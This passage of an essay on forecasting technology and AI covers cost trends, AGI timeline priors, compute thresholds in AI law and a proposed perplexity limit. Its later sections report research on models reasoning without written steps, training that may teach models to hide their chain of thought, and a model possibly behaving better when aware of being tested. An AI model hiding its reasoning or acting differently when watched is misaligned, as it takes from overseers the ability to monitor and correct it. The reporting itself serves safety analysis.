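Here y(t) is the log of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level and doesn't return to an old trend line.

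To forecast τ years ahead, they take today's log cost and add τ times the average change over the past m years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the last bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope. If a forecaster uses five past changes to look twenty years ahead, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from the slope. With 33 past changes, the slope term falls to about 12.

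Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each past date, they forecast up to twenty years ahead using only the previous six years of data, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the model predicted once they allowed for one year's shock tending to resemble the last. They had chosen the strength of that resemblance to match the errors, so the test was not entirely independent. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

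In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. The model's middle estimate for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 5 percent chance that panels will cost more than in 2013. If successive shocks were unrelated, that chance would be about 1 percent. Panels were already selling for around $0.10 in 2024, so the price has fallen faster than the middle estimate, but it has stayed within the model's 95 percent range.

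The test is weaker evidence about changes of technology than it seems. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in 1967 could not have known to drop it. Their result therefore applies to technologies that kept improving, and the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake was to assume that reactors would be one of them. Experts did no better in that case, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

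Most of the 53 series also follow one product. Black-and-white televisions, for example, got about 7 percent cheaper every year. A forecaster could have extended that trend accurately without learning whether anyone would want a black-and-white set after colour arrived. The DNA sequencing series comes closer to following a job, because it gives the cost of reading a human-sized genome, and laboratories changed their method partway through. Its yearly shocks are the largest in the collection. This single case suggests that a cost forecast needs a wider range when the trend runs across a change of method.

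Cost trends also seem safer to extrapolate than trends in how much people use. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that they had no good error estimates for this extrapolation. It will miss by a wide margin, since solar power supplied well under 20 percent even of the world's electricity in 2025.

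Fitting a second curve to the same history gives little reassurance that a forecast is right. The learning curve that Dosi and Nelson describe predicts cost from total production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts made each way and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Using both curves still gives only one viewpoint, and the forecaster John Vanston advises using at least two, such as trends and expert judgment, according to the National Research Council.

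### The trouble with S-curves

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, traced 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically stayed flat for years, jumped, and went flat again. They found little evidence of the single S-curve that many forecasters expect, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If technologies reliably followed such a curve, the levelling off would show when a replacement was due. But a forecaster who mistook one of the flat stretches for the top of the curve would have dismissed the technology too early.

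Computer screens show how this can mislead a company. Liquid-crystal displays first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes retook the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes and by 2006 needed a joint venture with Samsung, which had backed liquid crystals.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, ran a harder test on 25 technologies. They hid the last five years of data and tried to predict them with various curves. On a logarithmic scale, the median error was 0.45 for steady exponential growth, 0.27 to 0.31 for three kinds of S-curve, and only 0.24 for assuming no change. Their own model, in which performance stays flat and then jumps, did best at 0.20. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, their model's error fell to 0.13, but the standard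 curves still did worse than assuming no change.

Farmer and Lafond found that trends work fairly well, which seems to contradict this result. The difference may arise because they studied costs, which tend to move every year, while Sood and colleagues measured the performance of the best product on sale, which often doesn't change for several years. Sood and colleagues also tested only one five-year period for each technology, which is too short to show the value of a slow trend. The cost evidence is more useful for a forecaster looking twenty years ahead, but the step pattern is a good reason not to declare deep learning finished after one year without improvement.

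### State the chance that the technology lasts

Forecasters don't have a century of price data for most claims about AI, so they have to estimate how likely each claim is with and without the present technology. One function-level claim is that by the end of 2035, AI agents will complete nearly all of a fixed set of freelance projects as well as a professional would. Another claim is that training the leading AI system will take more than 10^27 operations by then. This is a mechanism-level claim because it depends on deep learning's need for enormous training runs, even though it doesn't mention deep learning.

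Suppose the first claim has a 0.70 chance of being true if deep learning is still dominant in 2035 and a 0.50 chance if something has replaced it. For the second claim, let the chances be 0.90 and 0.20. Counting from 2010, deep learning is 16 years old and has 9 years to run, so the Lindy estimate of its persistence is 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64. The mixture equation then gives

function-level claim: 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.63

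mechanism-level claim: 0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.20 ≈ 0.65

A forecaster who took deep learning for granted would have given the second claim a probability of 0.90, which is 25 percentage points too high on these figures. The same mistake produces an error of only 7 points on the first claim. These inputs are illustrative, and the persistence probability is especially uncertain.

| Persistence probability | Where it might come from | Function-level claim | Mechanism-level claim |
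|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Lindy estimate with age measured in research effort that doubles every two years | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0.61 | Lindy estimate, counting from 2012 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.64 | Lindy estimate, counting from 2010 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | A forecaster who sees no serious rival | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | An unstated assumption | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The chance of each claim after a replacement is just as hard to judge. The example assumes that a change of technology makes the function-level claim less likely, perhaps because developers lose years in switching. But developers usually switch because the new method is better. If the claim's chance after a replacement were 0.85 instead of 0.50, its overall chance would rise to 0.75, higher than its chance if deep learning lasts. If deep learning stalls and nothing replaces it, it still counts as dominant, so the bad outcomes of a stall belong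 in the first half of the equation. Forecasters who put them in the second half will make replacement look worse than it is.

When a rival is already on sale, its price can improve on the Lindy estimate. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar panels but isn't getting cheaper. If solar keeps improving at 10 percent a year, the two have an even chance of having crossed after

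log(3) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 11 years

and the model gives a probability for every other year as well. This only works if both technologies have a price record, so it is no help with a rival that exists only in a laboratory. Nor does a cheaper technology always take over at once.

In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that new technologies often strengthen the ones people expect them to replace. This is a reason not to set the probability of persistence too low. The number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, even though both supporters and opponents of the railway had expected it to replace them. Goods and passengers still had to get to the station. The example also shows why forecasters have to specify the job when they estimate persistence, since horses lost long-distance coach travel to the railways but gained many short trips.

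### Make one estimate that names no method

A forecaster who has thought hard about deep learning should also make an estimate that ignores it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about AGI after going into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI hasn't arrived. Their estimate would be the same whether researchers spent those years on expert systems or neural networks.

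In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Let 1/X be the chance that a reasonable person would have given to the first year, and let n be the number of years of failure so far. Then

P(AGI within t years) = t ÷ (X − 1 + n + t)

This is the Lindy formula with X − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Davidson began with a rule by the mathematician Laplace, which amounts to setting X at 2. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036. But it implies, absurdly, that researchers in 1956 should have been 91 percent confident of AGI within ten years.

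To better estimate the chance of success in the first year, Davidson looked at groups of comparable projects, known as reference classes. One contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and another contains technologies that transformed work and society. He also looked at how long famous mathematical conjectures had stayed open. He settled on a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

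| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central choice) | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The answer depends mostly on the reference class, and people can reasonably disagree about which one AGI belongs to. Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent rise in total research effort as an attempt, which gave a central estimate of 8 percent, and each 1 percent rise in the largest amount of training compute, which gave 15 percent. After combining all the versions and leaving some room for AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent. The compute version still depends on an assumption about method, because it assumes that more computation brings AGI closer. That assumption would fail if AGI came from a successor that needs little compute, as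 Byrnes expects.

The larger weakness is that the estimate ignores how good AI has become. The number of failed years reaches 70 by the end of 2026, which lowers the central calendar-year figure for 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, even though AI agents improved enormously on the Remote Labor Index over the last of those years. This omission probably makes near-term estimates too low today. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists the same fault but says it makes them too high, because AI systems were then still nowhere near AGI.

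The result is useful as Davidson intended it, as a starting point to revise in light of other evidence. A forecaster who accepts 2.6 percent as the starting point but now gives AGI by 2036 a 70 percent chance needs other evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nearly 90. The recent progress of language models may well be that strong, but the forecaster has to say so explicitly and then ask how much of that evidence would still count if language models stopped improving.

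### Write down the assumptions and watch them

Even a careful forecast depends on assumptions that may later fail. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a method called *Assumption-Based Planning* for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Dewar described it in a 2002 book of the same name. The planner lists a plan's assumptions and picks out those that are both *load-bearing* (the plan would have to change a great deal if they failed) and *vulnerable* (plausible events could make them fail in time to matter). For each of these, the planner chooses signposts, *shaping actions* to help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

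Suppose an electricity company plans to build five large power plants by 2035 to supply AI data centres. One load-bearing assumption is that the leading AI systems will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. This assumption is vulnerable because Byrnes, or someone with similar views, might be right that a successor will need only a thousandth as much. But the plan may depend less on the assumption than it seems to. If Jevons's argument about efficient engines also applies to AI, people might use so much more AI once it was cheaper that data centres would need just as much power.

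The company needs signposts that distinguish a new method from ordinary progress. By John Crox's figures, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a hundredfold gain would normally take more than four years. A sensible signpost is therefore a system that matches the best models on real work within a year of their release, after training with less than a hundredth of their computation. Another is two successive quarters in which data-centre owners cancel more power contracts than they sign. Total electricity use by data centres would be a poor signpost, because centres ordered during a boom will keep opening after it ends, as reactors did in the 1970s.

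The company can do little to shape AI research, but it could offer cheaper power to customers who commit for twenty years. As a hedge, it could build the plants one at a time, close to cities that could use the electricity if the data centres didn't.

Signposts directly counter assumption drag, because the planner decides what would count as failure before anyone is tempted to explain it away. They can still come too late, as they would if a successor could appear as suddenly as Byrnes thinks. The listing stage is even weaker, because the assumptions everyone shares are the hardest to notice. Dewar suggested searching a plan for statements about what "will" or "must" happen, but this finds only the assumptions that someone wrote down.

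### Choose actions that do tolerably well

Sometimes the probabilities are too uncertain to build a plan on. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, proposed in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that planners should then look for actions that do tolerably well in a wide range of futures, an approach now called *robust decision making*. A computer runs each possible action through thousands of futures, and the planners find the futures where it fails badly, change the action and try again. In the book's main example, about economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, policies with fixed targets failed in some futures. The three researchers preferred a policy that set an early target but relaxed it if the cost proved too high.

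They compare actions by *regret*, which is how much worse an action does in a given future than the best action would have done. The table applies this to the electricity company, with invented profits in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Large training runs continue | New method cuts demand for power | New method, but much more use of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build five plants now | 10 | −8 | 4 | 8 |
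| Build in stages | 7 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Wait | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Building everything now earns the most if large training runs continue, but loses $8 billion if a new method cuts demand. Building in stages is never more than $3 billion worse than the best choice. If the company trusted its probabilities and thought the last two futures equally likely, building everything now would have the higher average profit only when the first future had more than a 57 percent chance. An estimate like 64 percent is far too rough to establish that the chance is above 57 percent, and even if it is right, the staged plan earns only slightly less on average.

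Congress's auditors did something similar in 1979 when they worked out what would happen if nuclear power stalled. The method depends on the planner having thought of the futures that matter, and a single far-fetched disaster can dominate the comparison. Some choices also can't be made in stages. The staged plan in this example is possible because a company can build power plants one at a time, whereas a half-built dam is useless.

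### Whether the methods improve accuracy

The evidence is best for cost trends. Farmer and Lafond's test shows that a forecaster can at least predict the size of the errors. Mullins found that forecasts from trends and models clearly beat guessing. No one seems to have run a comparable test of Assumption-Based Planning or robust decision making. Both are meant to improve decisions rather than predictions, so their success is harder to measure.

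Some experimental evidence supports splitting a forecast into parts, as the mixture equation does. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had people estimate unfamiliar quantities either directly or by multiplying several smaller estimates. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise often made the estimates worse. A forecast of AI in 2035 belongs with the uncertain cases, although the experiments used quantities that anyone could look up, not events decades away.

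An older experiment supports asking explicitly whether the dominant technology will be replaced. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". When the list left out several major causes, people should have judged "all other problems" about six times as likely, but they only about doubled their estimate. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing causes. A forecaster who lists only futures built on deep learning will probably also give too little weight to all other futures.

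Critics can object that this hedging makes a forecast too vague to be wrong. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95 percent range of about $0.02 to $1.18 per watt for the price of a solar panel in 2030, and Davidson's probabilities for AGI range from 1 to 18 percent. No one could check a forecast that AI may transform the economy at some time and by some method.

The objection is fair for forecasts made in words, but a probability can be graded. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If claims like the one about training runs come true 65 percent of the time, a forecaster who gives each of them 0.90 will average 0.29, and one who gives 0.65 will average 0.23. Saying 0.50 every time guarantees 0.25. Forecasters therefore score best when they hedge by about the right amount, which here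 means giving a probability near 0.65.

A single forecast for 2035 can't show which forecaster is better, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Comparing forecasters requires dozens of forecasts, preferably including some that fall due within a year or two. Signposts can serve as these short-term forecasts if each has a date and a probability, such as a 5 percent chance that a cheap rival will match the leading models by the end of 2027.

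## AI rules and safety research tied to today's systems

Laws and research programmes also contain forecasts, though nobody scores those forecasts for accuracy. For instance, the American law that once required utilities to stop burning natural gas was based on a forecast that gas would run short. Today's AI laws mostly assume that a dangerous system will need an enormous training run. OpenAI has proposed a limit designed for systems that predict text, and much safety research assumes that future systems will resemble LLMs.

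### Training compute as a legal trigger

Laws usually define "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, by the amount of computation used to train them, according to the think tank Third Way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that most of the law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

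Compute appeals to legislators because it tends to rise with ability, a relationship that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes as the scientific basis for such thresholds. A developer can also calculate it in advance. An ordinary transformer needs about six operations per parameter for each piece of text it learns from, so a network with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion pieces of text will take

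6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

A regulator can check a reported figure for training compute against the number of chips used and how long they ran, but nobody can test what a model can do until it has been trained.

But the amount of ability that a given amount of compute buys keeps changing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as John Crox's figures suggest, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in

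log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

On that assumption, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from September 2025 with less than 3 × 10^25.

Leading models already fall below California's threshold. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

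backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and considers it bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply adds that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have exceeded 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but its other models don't trigger the duties that apply to each new frontier model.

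Neither law counts the computation a model uses after release. If a model writes 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning before answering instead of 1,000, it uses about a hundred times as much computation and will often give a better answer, but the computation used to train it stays the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that abilities increasingly come from this extra computation and from the software around a model, so rules based on a model's own characteristics may quickly go out of date.

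Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that a numerical cut-off helps keep rules narrow and proportionate even though nothing special happens at the exact number, and that legislators will have to update it. Updating is fairly easy under the EU's law, because the European Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California only the legislature can change the number, but SB 53 requires a state department to recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions.

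Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. At threefold gains a year, that would make up for about two years of lost coverage in California. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected in October that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A revenue test like California's would protect most start-ups.

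Lowering the compute threshold can't help if a successor to today's systems needs very little compute, as Byrnes expects. The laws' definitions would also cause trouble. SB 53 covers only models trained on "a broad data set", and lawyers could dispute whether that covers a system that learns from its own experience, as AlphaZero did. The Commission's 2025 guidelines identify a general-purpose model partly by its ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A highly capable system could do none of these things, though the guidelines treat the test as indicative, not final.

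### A limit measured in perplexity

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, in order to preserve human control. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

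They suggested *perplexity* as the yardstick, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

loss = average of −log(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

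Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a modern AI system's intelligence comes mainly from training a predictor on a huge amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Perplexity also avoids the main fault of a compute threshold, because a more efficient algorithm improves the score.

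Kaplan objected that perplexity doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. As part of his evidence, he compared OpenAI's own losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

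A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models improved enormously. Nobody can directly compare two companies' scores either, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

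Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could raise it without harming the finished product. Making a finished model look less capable is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic gave four recent models of different sizes similar training after pretraining, then scored their misbehaviour in an automated audit. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

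All these objections concern language models. Perplexity might not measure anything useful for a system that isn't a text predictor. A text diffusion model, for example, revises a whole passage over several rounds, so it doesn't naturally produce a probability for each next word. Kaplan lists a switch to text diffusion among the ways a developer could distort its loss. Such a model still uses deep learning, so perplexity could become unreliable even if developers don't abandon deep learning.

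We could still ask any intelligent system to guess the next word, but the results would be misleading. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues gave people this task in 2022, the people did worse than one of the smallest versions of GPT-3. Perplexity, which scores these guesses, therefore ranks a human scientist below a program that could barely stay on topic for a page. A brain-like AGI might rank just as low and stay well within the limit. Perplexity is also an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds people, since AI passed them on this scale years ago.

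Perplexity can still be useful for the next few years because every company likely to sign such an agreement now builds text predictors. Pachocki suggested using it alongside other measurements. But like DARPA's rules per second, perplexity is tied to a particular mechanism, so an agreement that relies on it needs a clause covering systems to which it doesn't apply.

### Which future systems to study

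In a 2016 essay, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should focus on *prosaic AGI*, meaning AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought researchers could start immediately because the methods already existed, and that a good solution would depend only weakly on details nobody yet knew, such as the design of the network. He also argued that if nobody could make such systems safe, the world would benefit from finding out early.

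Paul Christiano expected prosaic AGI to learn mainly by reinforcement learning and did not foresee that predicting text would come first. In 2017 he and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Developers later used the same method to make language models helpful. The research carried over from one kind of deep learning system to a very different kind, but this doesn't show whether it would carry over to a system without deep learning.

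Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) preferred theory that didn't depend on how AI was built. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. They treated the probabilities as prices at which traders could bet on the statements, and showed how to set them so that no trader whose strategy can be computed quickly could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The result holds however AI is built, but the procedure is far too slow to use, and no leading developer builds systems that way. In 2024 MIRI moved most of its effort to policy because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

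Omohundro's arguments, which also assumed no particular method of building AI, gave engineers little to build. Byrnes's more specific work on the brain could give the designers of a brain-like AGI something close to usable code, but it would probably help much less with any other successor to today's systems.

### When models stop writing out their reasoning

A safety method can become less reliable even when the dominant technology stays the same. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so language models have had to solve hard problems by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. Checking those steps for bad intent relies on models needing to write them down, and better training can reduce that need.

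The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before solved only problems that take about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra is still a large language model, so these results would not have contradicted a forecast that LLMs would remain dominant.

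Models still need to write out their reasoning for longer work, such as the day-long software tasks they now often finish, but deciding to mislead a user might not take 40 minutes of thought.

Developers can also damage this safeguard by accident. If training rewards a model for making its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), look good, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such mistakes and warns that later models could partly inherit the problem.

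The best argument for OpenAI's proposed limit on how low pretraining loss can fall is that it would slow the growth of hidden reasoning. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss falls. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the models that companies use as monitors to improve as well.

AISI had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode, and then tracked the relevant properties in each new model, which is how signposts should work. Even so, some of those properties weakened faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had anticipated, as they acknowledge in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

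### What the alternatives cost

Rules could depend on what a system can do. Kaplan would track a general score of ability after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure what a system does, so they would apply just as well to a brain-like AGI. Open Philanthropy pointed out that rules like these suit people with very different views about AI progress, because they take effect only when a dangerous ability appears. But it also judged that tests of ability were not on track to be good enough to trigger such rules.

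Good tests are slow and expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which an American government agency would have to evaluate leading models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline, so the rule would constrain them only to the extent that the agency had enough staff and tools to finish on time. Tests also come after training, when a dangerous system already exists and someone could steal it. A low compute threshold can help officials choose which systems to test, provided they can also add systems that fall below it, as the Commission can.

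Spending is another possible trigger. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that ignores compute and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. This test would still work after a change of method, unless the new method cost too little to meet the thresholds. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors instead check what share of a company's computation goes into making AI more capable. In their example the share is 64 percent, and they estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their rule would cover many small training runs as well as one large one, but auditors would need to see nearly everything a company does with its chips.

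Scheduled reviews are less burdensome, and a yearly review is frequent enough while efficiency improves threefold a year, but it might come too late if a successor technology appears suddenly. Someone also has to act on the review, and a threshold becomes harder to change as more laws adopt it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They also note that acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. A 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI provides for regular reviews but still starts from the 10^26 threshold.

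Safety researchers can hedge by dividing their effort. Suppose the benefit of studying each kind of system grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money does twice the good. If p is the chance that developers build AGI with deep learning, and x is the share of the budget for deep learning, the total expected benefit is proportional to

p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x)

which is greatest when

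x ÷ (1 − x) = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

Someone who puts p at 0.90 should then spend about 99 percent on deep learning, and someone who puts it at 0.64 should spend 76 percent. If returns diminish faster, so that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, the best shares are 90 and 64 percent. A field that spends nearly everything on language models may therefore be dividing its money sensibly, but only if its researchers have good reason to be that confident.

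The formula treats the two kinds of research as separate, although Christiano's method carried over from simulated robots to language models and some theory would apply to both. It also assumes that money is equally useful in each, which leaves out the advantage that researchers can experiment on language models now.

AI companies can also hedge against a change in technology by adopting any new method early. *The Checklist*, a safety plan based on Anthropic's position, treats missing a "transformative paradigm shift" as a threat to safety work, because researchers need access to the most advanced systems. The drawback is that a company has to keep racing to stay at the frontier. Studying a possible successor to today's systems has a similar drawback, since anyone who works out how to ensure that a brain-like AGI is kind may also help someone else work out how to build one.
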